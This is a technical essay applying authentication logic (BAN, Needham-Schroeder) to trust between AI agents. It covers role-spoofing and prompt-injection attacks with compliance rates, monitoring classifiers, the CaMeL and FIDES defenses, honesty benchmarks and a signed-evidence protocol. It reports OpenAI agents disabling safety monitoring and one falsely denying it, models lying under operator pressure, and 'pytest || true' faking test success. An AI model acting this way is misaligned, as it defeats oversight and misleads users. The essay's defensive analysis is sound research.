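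So when A sends B its summary under their shared key, B can correctly conclude that A said refunds are approved, but has no reason to conclude that Alice, or anyone else with authority, said it. If A's model leaves out the words "according to this page" to save space, B receives a stranger's claim as A's own and may trust it as much as anything else A says. The forwarding mark would help only if B could rely on A to use it properly, since B can't inspect A's local state to check what A has received.

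### The attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol

B can be right about who said something and still draw the wrong conclusion, if the words were meant for someone else. The insider attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol exploits this. Write {m}_pkA for m encrypted with A's public key. If both parties already have each other's public keys, the protocol consists of three messages:

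1. A → B: {n_A, A}_pkB
2. B → A: {n_A, n_B}_pkA
3. A → B: {n_B}_pkB

Only B can decrypt the first message, so A concludes that B has answered when n_A comes back. Likewise, only A can decrypt the second, so B concludes that A has answered when n_B comes back. Gavin Lowe showed in 1995 that B's conclusion can be wrong if A starts a session with an insider, I.

1. A → I: {n_A, A}_pkI. A opens an ordinary session with I.
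2. I → B: {n_A, A}_pkB. I decrypts A's message and encrypts it again for B, who takes it for a request from A.
3. B → A: {n_A, n_B}_pkA. B answers the supposed request. I cannot read the answer, so it simply lets A have it.
4. A → I: {n_B}_pkI. A finds the nonce it sent to I, takes the message for I's answer, and returns the other nonce to I.
5. I → B: {n_B}_pkB. I now has n_B and sends it to B. B concludes that it has been talking to A.

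The intruder I also ends up with both nonces, which A and B might later use as shared secrets. With Lowe's repair, the second message of the protocol becomes {B, n_A, n_B}_pkA, so A notices the wrong name in step 4 of the attack and stops. The intruder can't replace the name because it can't decrypt the message, and it can't build a new message because it doesn't know n_B.

When B receives its nonce in the last step of the attack, the statement "A said n_B" is true. A said it a moment ago, but to I. BAN's *said* takes a speaker and a message but no addressee, so the logic cannot express B's mistake directly.

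Burrows and colleagues had analyzed this protocol without finding the attack. They used a second form of the message-meaning rule, which Abadi and Tuttle restate for shared secrets such as passwords. If P believes that Y is a secret between P and Q, and P sees X combined with Y, then P may believe that Q said X. The BAN analysis treats the two nonces as such secrets, and it assumes from the start that B believes n_B is a secret between A and B. The derivation is valid, but this assumption excludes the attack, in which A gives n_B to I.

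The same repair applies to AI agents. If A signs "Approved, go ahead" in a conversation with one agent, that agent can pass the signed words to B, who will correctly conclude that A said them but can't tell from them whom A was addressing or what A was approving. The signed text needs to state both.

### Role labels

A language-model agent also has to attribute text within its own input, where role labels serve as the from field. The software that assembles the input writes these labels with special markers, and if a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary text. Outside text therefore cannot contain a genuine marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a model could always identify the source of a passage by looking back to the last genuine marker, and that even a two-layer network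 could do this.

Under the standard definition of knowledge, the agent knows which text came from a tool because the markers are part of its local state. We need experiments to find out what the agent actually concludes using its model, which is a question about algorithmic knowledge.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations which role the model assigns to each token. They trained it on passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage under five labels: system, user, reasoning, reply and tool. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only how the label itself affects the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b and looked at the text the model had written as its own reasoning.

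| Labels on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning text counts as reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labeled as user text | 85% |

With correct labels, the classifier gave the user's text a 3% probability of being reasoning and the model's replies 5%, so it was not simply calling everything reasoning. When the reasoning carried the user label, the classifier gave it only a 2% probability of being user text, so the label made almost no difference.

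These figures come from one conversation, but Ye and colleagues also tested four open models on 200 real conversations. They labeled user messages as tool output. The average probability that this text was user text was between 76% and 88%, depending on the model, and the probability that it was tool output never exceeded 20%. They found a similar weakness in system text, which registered less as system text the later it came in the input. Adding more system labels did not change this.

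A classifier's reading of activations is only indirect evidence of what a model takes a passage to be. Edelman and colleagues asked the models directly, by picking out a few words and asking whether the message containing them was a tool result. They found that style only partly explains the models' answers. Models also rely on formatting that resembles the boundaries between messages, and different models weigh the two cues differently. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated formatting did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with misleading content.

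To see whether such errors affect what agents do, Edelman and colleagues compared how often a model carried out a harmful request from the user with how often it carried out the same request when it arrived in a tool result, disguised as a user's message. This comparison separates mistakes about the source from a general willingness to comply. GPT-5.4 carried out 49.8% of the requests from the user and 47.8% of those from the tool. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% and 29.7%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, which carried out 34.8% and 22.0%.

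The message-meaning rule works only if nobody without k can build {X}_k. Anyone can write like a user or like a model thinking aloud, so an agent that infers "the user said this" from "this reads like the user" is wrongly treating style as a secret key. The error is especially serious when a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning, because a model normally acts on its own conclusions without checking where they came from.

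### Identities claimed in conversation

A person can also tell a model who they are. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) describe telling each of five models, in September 2026, that it was talking to one of its original developers. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to write questions that only a developer could answer. Claude refused, saying it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but maintained that good answers would show what the person knew, not who they were. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the person as a developer.

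A question and answer can establish identity if the answer is a secret that only the right person shares with the questioner. Passwords work this way, and BAN's rule for shared secrets requires it. The models' tests did not meet this condition. The researchers had prepared their answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge. The models had no record of the right answers, so they could judge only whether an answer sounded like a developer's.

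Abbas and Xu report only whether each model accepted the claim, so their results show that models can accept it but not how often they do. They found no sign that accepting it changed what a person was allowed to do. When asked, Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status brought no extra access, but this evidence is only the models' descriptions of their own permissions. Llama kept refusing requests for passwords and server names. The practical danger would come from software that stored the model's acceptance of the claim and later treated it as a login.

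### Can training or monitoring fix attribution?

Edelman and colleagues first tried training the open model Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of imitation had completely fooled. They trained one copy against misleading content and another against imitated formatting. Each copy became very good at resisting the kind it had trained on, including new examples. But training against imitated formatting gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content helped with only a few kinds of imitated formatting, and accuracy on those reached just 36.2%.

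A very small model trained from scratch suggests why. At first it identified speakers by the content of their messages. Training against misleading content taught it to look at formatting, but not to tell genuine markers from imitations. Relying on content or formatting gives the right answer on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training does not push a model to learn the reliable method, which is to recognize genuine markers.

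Their other approach is to monitor the model. The software that runs the model always has a record of each passage's true source. A classifier similar to that of Ye and colleagues estimates which source the model treats the passage as coming from, and the software raises an alarm if that estimate differs from the true source. The classifier worked best when they trained it on conversations made of random tokens, which contain no style to learn from. It separated normal inputs from successful impersonations almost perfectly, and at false-alarm rates below 1% it did better than classifiers trained on realistic attacks.

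Asking the model who had sent each passage also worked at first, but it was slow, and an attacker who knew about the question could include text telling the model how to answer. Neither check can detect a false statement that the model attributes correctly. If a web page falsely states that Alice approved the refund, and the model attributes that statement to the web page, the attribution matches the actual source and there is no disagreement to detect.

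### Tracking sources in a program outside the model

Since the software already knows where each passage came from, a designer can have it keep track of sources itself, and limit what the model can do with text from doubtful ones. The ideal that such designs aim for is *noninterference*, a property that security researchers introduced in the 1980s. Let t be the inputs an agent should trust, such as the user's request, let u be the untrusted inputs, such as web pages, and let Act(t, u) be the actions the agent takes. Untrusted inputs do not interfere with the actions if

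Act(t, u) = Act(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

In other words, changing the web pages never changes what the agent does. If the model samples its output at random, the probabilities of the actions must stay the same. Equivalently, someone who knows t and watches only the agent's actions can never learn anything about u.

Full noninterference is too strict for most agents. If Alice approves a refund by email, the size of the refund has to depend on that email. Practical designs therefore protect some aspects of the agent's behavior and apply explicit rules to the rest.

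*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that protects an agent's choice of actions. One language model receives the user's request but not the tools' output. It writes a short program, such as one that finds Alice's email about order 81, extracts the amount and refunds it. A second model, which cannot call any tools, reads the email and returns the amount. An interpreter runs the program and records the sources of every value. Planted text in the email may change the amount, but it cannot add a payment to somebody else, because the program already fixes which tools to call. Before each call, the interpreter also checks a policy, which might require a refund amount to come only from an authenticated message.

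On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for testing agents against planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. The design works least well on tasks whose steps depend on something the agent has to read first. For example, if the user's request is "do whatever Alice asks in her email", the first model can't write the program in advance.

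FIDES, a design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible because it lets one model plan step by step. Its software labels every piece of data by how far the agent can trust it and who may read it. Results from untrusted sources go into named variables, and the planning model sees only the names. It can pass a variable to a tool unread, or have a separate model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. If the planning model reads untrusted text, the software lowers the trust label on everything the model writes afterwards, and a policy can block important actions that depend on it. The agent then can't complete tasks that require such an action after reading untrusted text, such as making a payment based on an unfamiliar web page.

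Both designs replace the model's guess about who is speaking with a record that a message's wording cannot alter. But the record shows only which channel a message came through, so an email from Alice's account is Alice's statement only if nobody else can use the account. The labels also apply only within the program that keeps them. When A sends B a summary, B's software can record that the text came from A. To find out which parts came from Alice and which from a web page, B has to rely on A's labels or get evidence it can check without trusting A.

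## From "she said it" to "it is true": freshness, honesty and authority

In the short protocol, B sends A a nonce n, A answers with {s, n, A}_k, and B concludes that A said (s, n). But A may have said this long ago, may not have believed it, or may have been mistaken. BAN deals with these possibilities through three more rules:

- *Freshness rule.* If P believes that X is fresh, P may believe that any message containing X is fresh.
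- *Nonce-verification rule.* If P believes that X is fresh and that Q said X, P may believe that Q believes X.
- *Jurisdiction rule.* If P believes that Q controls X (has authority over it) and that Q believes X, P may believe X.

The last two rules are meant for statements, but s is only a random value. Pucella therefore reads A's message as the claim σ that s is a secret between A and B. B then reasons as follows.

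1. B believes that A said (σ, n), by the message-meaning rule.
2. B believes that n is fresh. (This is an assumption. B has just generated n.)
3. B believes that (σ, n) is fresh, by the freshness rule.
4. B believes that A believes (σ, n), by the nonce-verification rule.
5. B believes that A believes σ, because an agent that believes a pair believes both halves.
6. B believes that A controls σ. (This is also an assumption.)
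7. B believes σ, by the jurisdiction rule.

The assumptions in lines 2 and 6 are explicit, but line 4 relies on an unstated assumption that A says only what it believes. This is why Pucella calls nonce verification an "honesty rule".

B has to apply the rules in this order. If B first splits the pair and concludes that A said σ, it can go no further, because a fresh pair can contain an old part. Syverson and Cervesato report that people often wrongly infer that each part of a fresh message is fresh.

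A must also encrypt σ and n together. If A encrypted them separately, an attacker could combine last year's {σ}_k with today's {n}_k, and B would mistake the old claim for a new one. Burrows and colleagues treat two separately encrypted parts as two messages, even if they arrive side by side.

Suppose that A's answer contains B's nonce and the statement "Alice approved a refund of up to $200." The nonce shows that A wrote the answer recently, but not when Alice approved anything, and A may have copied the statement from a year-old note. Line 6 is a bigger problem, because Alice has authority over what Alice approved and A does not. Without that line, B can conclude only that A believes Alice approved the refund.

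### Recent, new and unpredictable

BAN divides time into the present, which starts when the current run of the protocol starts, and the past, which is everything before that. Burrows and colleagues assume that any belief an agent holds in the present lasts until the protocol ends. The nonce-verification rule depends on this assumption because it infers what A believes now from what A said a moment ago.

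The assumption is reasonable for an exchange of three messages, but two language-model agents may work together for hours, during which Alice can withdraw her approval or A can change its mind.

Halpern and colleagues replace the two periods with a window of l steps, and the analyst chooses l. In their 2017 translation of BAN, a message m is fresh if, as of l steps ago, nobody had sent any string containing m. The condition applies to every agent's messages, not only those of the agent that generated the nonce.

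That detail explains why B should make its nonces unpredictable as well as new. Suppose B uses a counter and will send 17 next. An attacker who knows this pretends to be B, sends A the number 17 today, and keeps A's answer {s, 17, A}_k. Next week B sends 17, and the attacker replies with the stored message. B has never used 17 before, but the attacker and A have both already sent it, so it is not fresh and line 2 of B's derivation is false. If B had chosen a random 128-bit number, the attacker would have had almost no chance of guessing it in advance.

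Halpern and colleagues treat freshness and unpredictability separately. They express freshness as a fact about past messages, and unpredictability as a probability distribution over the nonces an agent might choose. Some protocols need only freshness. In Kerberos, a login system from MIT that Burrows and colleagues analyzed, the sender puts the current time into its message. Anyone can predict a timestamp, but this doesn't help an attacker who can't get the sender to use a future timestamp.

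### What belief and authority amount to

Halpern and colleagues translate *believes* and *controls* using knowledge and probability. They write K_i^0 φ when agent i knows that φ has probability one. Let *good* be the statement that the run is one of the analyst's good runs, in which, for example, no attacker guesses a key by luck. Then:

- *i believes F* means ¬K_i^0 ¬good ∧ K_i^0(good ⇒ F).
- *i controls F* means K_i^0(good ⇒ F) ⇔ F.

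The first formula spells out the earlier definition of belief: i is not certain that the run is bad, and is certain of F on the condition that the run is good. So line 7 of the derivation means that B is certain of σ provided nothing has gone wrong.

How reliable such a belief is depends on how likely good runs are. With long random keys, nearly every run is good. An analyst could also define good runs as those in which A has not read any planted instructions. B's derivation would still be valid, but bad runs might be common, which would give B much less reason to act on the conclusion.

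In a more general version of the translation, Halpern and colleagues let an agent believe something with a probability below one. An analyst then has to track how the doubts add up. If B is at least 95% sure of each of four assumptions, it may be as little as 80% sure that all four are true.

The formula for *controls* means that i believes F exactly when F is true. It rules out both mistaken beliefs about F and F becoming true without i noticing. This fits Alice and her own approvals, but not an incomplete database that is never wrong about the orders it lists. The definition in *A semantics for BAN logic* works better for such cases because it requires only that whatever i believes about F is right.

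Even the weaker definition is demanding. Syverson and Cervesato write that an agent that controls a statement cannot make a mistake in asserting it. BAN weakens this a little, since B concludes only that it believes σ, not that σ is true, but they find this makes little difference in practice.

Authority normally covers a family of statements. A key server has authority over "k is a good key for A and B" for every k, because nobody knows in advance which key it will generate. Similarly, Alice might have authority over "a refund of x dollars is approved" for every x up to 200.

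Delegation makes the scope of "every" important. Burrows and colleagues point out that two readings come apart when one agent has authority over another's authority. Adapted to refunds, they are:

- For every x, Alice controls whether A controls "a refund of x dollars is approved".
- Alice controls whether, for every x, A controls "a refund of x dollars is approved".

On the first reading, Alice can give A authority over just a $40 refund. On the second, B can trust her only on whether A has authority over refunds of all amounts. "Alice lets A handle refunds" could mean either, so an agent that acts on it has to choose one reading.

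### When the rules are sound

Halpern and colleagues prove that their translation makes BAN's rules valid, but the conditions differ from rule to rule.

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Message-meaning | Dolev-Yao agents, no extra prior information, and a receiver that never forges a sender field |
| Nonce-verification | Dolev-Yao agents, no extra prior information, an honest speaker, and a system that "maintains goodness" |
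| Jurisdiction and the remaining rules | Dolev-Yao agents and no extra prior information |

A system maintains goodness if no agent becomes certain, during a good run, that the run is bad. Without this condition, A could wrongly become certain that a good run is bad and so have no beliefs in the formal sense. B could not then conclude that A believes what A just said.

The jurisdiction rule needs no honesty condition because it starts from what A believes, and B has already used honesty to infer that belief. The theorem also doesn't establish whether B's premises are true. Halpern and colleagues call soundness the minimum one can ask of a translation, and note that translating every BAN formula as "true" would also make the rules valid.

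Language-model agents can meet most of these conditions well enough. In the 2017 model, every agent can send any formula, so A's model can write "Alice approved" at any time without causing a problem. The Dolev-Yao condition restricts only what agents can do with items such as keys, nonces and encrypted messages, and ordinary software handles those. A model's general knowledge technically violates the condition on prior information, but it would threaten the proof only if it included something like a secret key. Software can also attach the right sender's name to each message.

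That leaves honesty. An honest agent, in the theorem's sense, never forges a sender field, and sends a formula F only if

K_i^0(F ∧ ○F ∧ … ∧ ○^l F),

where ○F means that F is true one step later. The agent must be certain that F is true and will stay true for l steps, the same l that defines freshness.

This requires more than sincerity. Suppose A tells B, "Nobody has refunded order 81 yet." The statement is true and A believes it, but another agent may pay the refund before B reads the message. A is honest in the everyday sense but not in the formal one, and if B relies on the statement, the customer may get the money twice.

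The condition also rules out sincere mistakes. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a requirement on what the speaker believes, but the formula requires certainty that does not depend on the run being good. By their definitions, an agent can be this certain of a false statement only in runs with probability zero. An agent that confidently repeats a planted claim therefore counts as dishonest, although it isn't lying.

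The nonce-verification rule also depends on memory. If A was certain that F would stay true and forgets nothing, A is still certain of F when B reads the message. But if A's software summarizes the conversation before then, A may no longer have any view about F. In that case, B's conclusion that A believes F is false, even though A was honest when it sent the message.

### Nessett's objection

Nessett's 1990 protocol shows how the rules can lead to a false conclusion when an assumption about honesty or authority is wrong. A sends B a timestamp and a new key k, both encrypted under A's private key, and B replies with a message encrypted under k. Nessett interprets the first message as the claim that k is a good key for A and B.

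Anyone with A's public key can read k, yet B correctly applies the rules and concludes that k is good. Only A has the private key, so B infers that A said k is good. The timestamp is fresh, so B infers that A believes k is good. B assumes that A has authority over keys, so B believes it too. From B's reply, A concludes that B believes k is good.

Nessett concluded that the logic was flawed because it covers who receives a key but not who must not receive it. Burrows and colleagues replied that they had explicitly excluded the release of secrets from their analysis. They also considered it absurd to assume that A believes in a key it is publishing, and a logic cannot guard against absurd assumptions.

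In a 1991 comment on this exchange, quoted by Syverson and Cervesato, Syverson accepted that no logic guards against bad premises, but pointed out that people make their counterexamples obvious on purpose. The danger is that someone will use the same form of argument where the error is hard to see. Burrows and colleagues would presumably say that we should assume A believes in a key only if A has good reason to. Syverson answered that we are trying to find out how to do that.

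The 2017 definitions partly answer the question. They translate "k is a good key for A and B" as "A and B can extract k and nobody else can." Once A has published k, an eavesdropper can extract it, so the statement is false. A cannot have been certain that it would stay true, so A is not honest in the theorem's sense. An analyst who examines the runs of Nessett's protocol will find this violation without having to notice that the premise is absurd.

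Boyd and Mao published two unsafe protocols that BAN seemed to approve. Van Oorschot, in *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic "failures"*, traced the first failure to ill-founded trust in a server's authority. As with Nessett, the rules worked correctly but were applied to an unjustified premise.

### Doing without honesty

Abadi and Tuttle argued in 1991 that a logic should not assume that agents are honest, in the sense of sending only what they believe. Some sensible protocols require an agent to forward messages that it doesn't necessarily believe. They also found the notion circular. What honest agents send depends on their beliefs, which depend on which runs are possible, which in turn depends on what the agents send. They cite work by Fagin and Halpern, who expressed honesty as the solution of an equation and showed that the equation may have no solution, or several.

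Abadi and Tuttle noticed that BAN uses the speaker's belief only as a stepping stone. B goes from "A said it" to "A believes it" and then straight on to "it is true". They removed the middle step by introducing *says*, which means "has said in the present", and two axioms:

- fresh(X) ∧ P said X → P says X
- P controls φ ∧ P says φ → φ

Nonce verification now concerns only when something was said, and authority applies to what an agent says. In the short protocol, B concludes that A says σ, assumes that A controls σ, and so believes σ.

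*A semantics for BAN logic* instead builds honesty into its definition of freshness: X is fresh if every agent that has said X together with a statement believes that statement. B may therefore know that its nonce is brand new and still not be justified in calling it fresh, because A might say it together with a statement that A does not believe.

Abadi and Tuttle's version suits language-model agents better because B needs only a record of how often A's statements on a topic turn out to be true, not a theory of what A's model believes. But their *controls* combines sincerity with competence. If A's reports prove unreliable, B can't use this logic to tell whether A is misreporting its beliefs or has false beliefs, which call for different remedies.

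### Saying what one does not believe

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the first problem separately. The researchers ask a language model a question in a way that brings out what it believes, then give it a reason to say something else and check whether its statement contradicts the belief. If a model says something false that it believes, it is inaccurate but not dishonest. The researchers complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as if they measured honesty.

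*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) sorts the test's more than 1,500 examples into six kinds. In some, the situation encourages the model to deny a well-known fact, to stand by a falsehood it produced earlier, or to make up statistics. In others, the model has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or write disinformation on request. In the remaining kind, which is closest to the refund case, the operator's instructions give the model certain facts in confidence and encourage it to tell the user a different story. Here the researchers don't need to ask what the model believes, because the facts are in its input.

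According to the same paper, even leading models readily lie under this kind of pressure. We can't infer from this how often agents lie in ordinary work, where nobody pushes them to. But B cannot see A's instructions, so it cannot rely on A's honesty unless it has some other reason to rule out runs in which A's operator asked for a false story. This holds even if A is honest whenever nobody interferes.

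The method also relies on the assumption that a model's answer to a neutral question reveals what it believes. This is plausible for widely documented facts, but models can encode facts that they fail to state when asked.

Agents sometimes make false statements without any such pressure. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports a case that OpenAI described in October 2026. While migrating a program for OpenAI, an agent removed the part that connected the program to a safety monitor, so that the program would match a reference version. It then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor." In a second case, an agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to switch them off.

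Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both cases occurred in internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe incidents. OpenAI suggested the behavior could be a "benign" form of over-persistence but acknowledged it had no satisfying explanation yet.

The false denial is a difficult case for the logic because the usual assumptions all look reasonable. The user knew which agent was speaking, the answer was recent, and an agent seems the natural authority on its own actions. From these premises, we can derive in BAN that the user believes the monitor is still in place.

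We can't be sure that the agent lied. It removed the safeguard deliberately, after considering whether to keep it, but it might have lost or overlooked the relevant text by the time it answered. The result is the same for the user, but a developer who wants to prevent the next case needs to know whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

### Saying what one does not know

An agent can also assert something without having any settled belief about it. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models do this. A model may answer each question or decline. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is, leaving partly correct answers aside,

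wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

It is the share of the questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it guessed instead of declining.

A rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of a model's answers are wrong. As an example, two imaginary models are each given 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
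| Model 1 | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Model 2 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

Model 1 guesses far more readily, but a receiver has less reason to doubt its answers because it knows more. The last column matters most when B is deciding whether to believe what A has just said. The hallucination rate is more useful for predicting how A will respond to a question outside its knowledge, such as whether Alice approved a refund that A has no record of. Even then, a test of general facts is only indirect evidence of how an agent reports on its own work.

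Unlike MASK, this test does not separate sincere errors from bluffing, since a model may believe a wrong answer. Both violate the 2017 honesty condition, so the distinction doesn't matter under that definition.

### Sincerity as a rule of the language

Designers of software agents tried to make honesty part of the language itself long before agents ran on language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, defined a set of message types for agents from different makers. One of them is *inform*. According to FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002), agent i may inform agent j of φ only if

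Bel_i φ ∧ ¬Bel_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ).

Bel_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j firmly believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j at least leans towards one of them. So i must believe φ and must not think that j already has an opinion on it. The standard has separate message types for confirming and correcting an opinion. The message is meant to make j believe φ, but the standard leaves j to decide whether i is sincere and reliable enough to be believed.

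The first condition is BAN's honesty assumption, turned into a rule that every agent must follow. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that nobody could check whether agents followed it. An outsider sees an agent's messages but not its beliefs. Even with access to the program, the outsider would need a systematic way to work out an agent's beliefs from an arbitrary program. No such method existed, so the rule gave a receiver little protection.

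Singh (1998), in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, proposed defining messages by their public consequences instead. When A informs B that the tests passed, A takes on a commitment to B that they did. The meaning of the message no longer depends on whether A believed it. An observer with a record of the messages and the test results can check whether A kept its commitment.

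This fits AI agents well, because a company can accept commitments on behalf of its agent without settling whether the agent has beliefs. The drawback is that B usually discovers a broken commitment only after paying the refund. Before then, the commitment gives B a reason to believe A only if somebody loses something when it is broken. The language model has nothing to lose, but A's operator does if B can identify the operator and make a claim against it.

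### Could interpretability research check sincerity?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, and their methods are relevant to part of Wooldridge's objection. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, which ranks possible answers by reading a model's activations, might be the method he found missing. An operator could run a similar classifier on each statement A makes and hold back those the model seems to represent as false. For a denial like the one OpenAI described, this check might show whether the agent still represented the monitor as removed.

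For now, a classifier would give evidence of honesty but would not verify it. It may detect falsehoods about record labels but miss those about what the agent did an hour ago. Researchers also need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and these are hardest to find where a lie would matter most. The soundness theorem requires honesty in every statement of every run, whereas a classifier checks one statement at a time and can be wrong.

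If another company runs A, B also can't see A's activations. A's operator could run the check and send B the result, but B would then have to trust the operator's report, which raises the same questions about honesty and authority as A's original message. An independent auditor with access to the model could help, but B would have to trust the auditor too.

The authority assumption in line 6 would still be needed even with better classifiers. Suppose A reads an email forged to look like it came from Alice and believes it is genuine. A perfect belief detector would correctly classify A as sincere, but the refund would still be unauthorized.

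## Messages that are credible without trust in the sender

Most of the rules that let B infer a fact from what A says rely on A being honest or well informed. The definition of knowledge doesn't require either, because it depends only on which points B can rule out. We can therefore use it to work out when a message alone is enough for B to know a fact.

Suppose a message reaches B at the point (r, m) and leaves B in the local state ℓ. By the definition of knowledge,

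K_B φ holds at (r, m) exactly when φ is true at every point (r′, m′) with r′_B(m′) = ℓ.

We can call this the *credibility condition*. If B did not know φ before the message arrived and the condition holds afterwards, the message has given B knowledge of φ. The condition requires only that B could not have reached state ℓ if φ were false, so the message does not have to state φ and B does not need any opinion of A. Since ℓ also contains B's keys, nonces and earlier messages, the same message can be credible to B but not to someone else.

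### Three ways to meet the condition

A message can be credible without trust in the sender if the sender could not build it if φ were false. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, gives the example of proving that 26,781 is not prime by pointing out that it equals 113 × 237. Even a habitual liar can prove it this way, because a prime has no such factors. Under K_B, B already knew that 26,781 is not prime, since this is true in every run, but the message adds to B's explicit knowledge, X_B. Alice's digital signature on an approval works similarly, provided nobody else can use her private key.

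B can also rely on a message that A could send if φ were false but would not. A might follow a protocol that forbids this, or have nothing to gain from it. B then has to know something about A's program or interests.

The remaining way is for a party other than the sender to record the event. B can rely on the record if the sender cannot forge it and the recorder would have made it only if the event had happened. B still depends on the recorder, but the recorder can be a simple program that never acts on the text of web pages or emails.

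### Cheap talk

Game theorists have studied when a sender's interests make its words believable. They use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything, and make claims the receiver can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want slightly different things.

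Their best-known example can be restated as a refund problem. The company owes a customer x dollars, where x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only A knows x. B wants to pay exactly x, while A wants B to pay x + 10. Each agent's loss grows with the square of the difference between the payment and the amount it prefers. If B believed every figure A named, A would add $10 to each. If B then subtracted $10, A would add $20, so exact figures are not credible.

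However, A can credibly tell B whether x is above or below 30. B then pays the average of the remaining range, which is $15 for "below" and $65 for "above". When x is exactly 30, A would like a payment of $40, which is halfway between the two, so it does not care which B pays. It prefers $15 when x is lower and $65 when x is higher, so it has no reason to lie. No more detailed report is credible here, and if A wanted an extra $25 or more, this report would not be credible either.

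B's new knowledge that x is below 30 satisfies the credibility condition. In the authentication logics, an analyst defines the set of runs by stipulating what A sends in each circumstance, whereas Crawford and Sobel use game theory to derive what A sends from what A wants.

A sender's interests can also make a message uninformative. In some versions of the Stag Hunt, a player benefits from the other's cooperation even when planning to defect, and so has a reason to promise cooperation whatever they plan to do. Aumann argued in 1990 that the other player learns nothing from such a promise.

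B may be wrong about A's interests. If planted text has redirected A, then A serves the attacker's interests rather than the ones B reasoned about.

### Records the sender cannot write

Marchal and colleagues want developers to build agents that deserve trust. Ghosh does not trust the sending agent and relies on records instead. In Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), agent A has no signing key. A separate service, the signer, holds the keys and keeps a log that A cannot write to.

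1. Before A uses a tool, the signer decides whether to allow it, refuse it or ask a person, and logs the decision.
2. For important calls, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer. If A runs the tool itself, the signer marks the result as A's own report.
3. To send a message, A writes it, attaches the log records that support its claims, and asks the signer to sign it. The signer refuses if A has named someone else as the sender.
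4. B checks the signature and the records against keys that it already trusts, without contacting anyone.

B can check that a record is in the log without seeing the rest. The signer hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs until one hash is left, and signs that hash. Given a record and the hashes it was combined with, B can recompute the final hash and compare it with the signed one. In Ghosh's refund example, the log has nine records, and four hashes are enough to check each record A cites. For a million records, 20 would be enough.

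B's software then gives each claim one of three results:

- *Proven*: the evidence is genuine, and a record that someone other than A determined establishes the claim.
- *Unproven*: A sent no evidence, or sent only its own report, or the software cannot tell whether the record matches the claim.
- *Failed*: the claim is malformed, the evidence is not genuine, or the records contradict the claim or do not support it.

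Suppose Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 on order 81.

| A's message | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund $120, with the records of Alice's approval | B accepts it, with the approval proven |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" with no evidence | B accepts it, but the tests are unproven |
| The same, with A's own report of the test result | B accepts it, but the tests are still unproven |
| The same, with the executor's record of the test result | B accepts it, with both claims proven |
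| Refund $120, with one digit of a record's hash changed | B rejects it |
| Refund $500, with the records of Alice's approval | B rejects it |

B should treat an unproven claim only as A's word. Under the credibility condition, A's own report never proves a claim, because A can report success in a run where the tests failed. The software ranks results from worst to best as failed, unproven and proven, and takes the best one that any matching record supports. More reports from A do not help, because they never support more than "unproven".

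Even a genuine record from the executor can fail to support the claim. The command `pytest || true` runs a test suite and then reports success whether or not the tests passed, so PCM rejects it as evidence that they did.

Approvals were harder to get right because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. A could ask Alice to approve a harmless request to read a file, and name that call "refund-81-approved". In an early draft of PCM, her approval would have counted as proof of A's claim. The current version requires three linked records, which show what A wanted to do, what the signer asked Alice, and what she answered. It also compares what she approved with what A is now asking for.

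### The benchmark

To test PCM, Ghosh generated 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, such as invented events, altered records, replayed messages and expired permissions. Ghosh labeled each message according to what had actually happened.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents) | 712 |
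| The sender's signature, with protection against replays | 682 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment authorizations | 504 |
| Signatures, log records and payment authorizations together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

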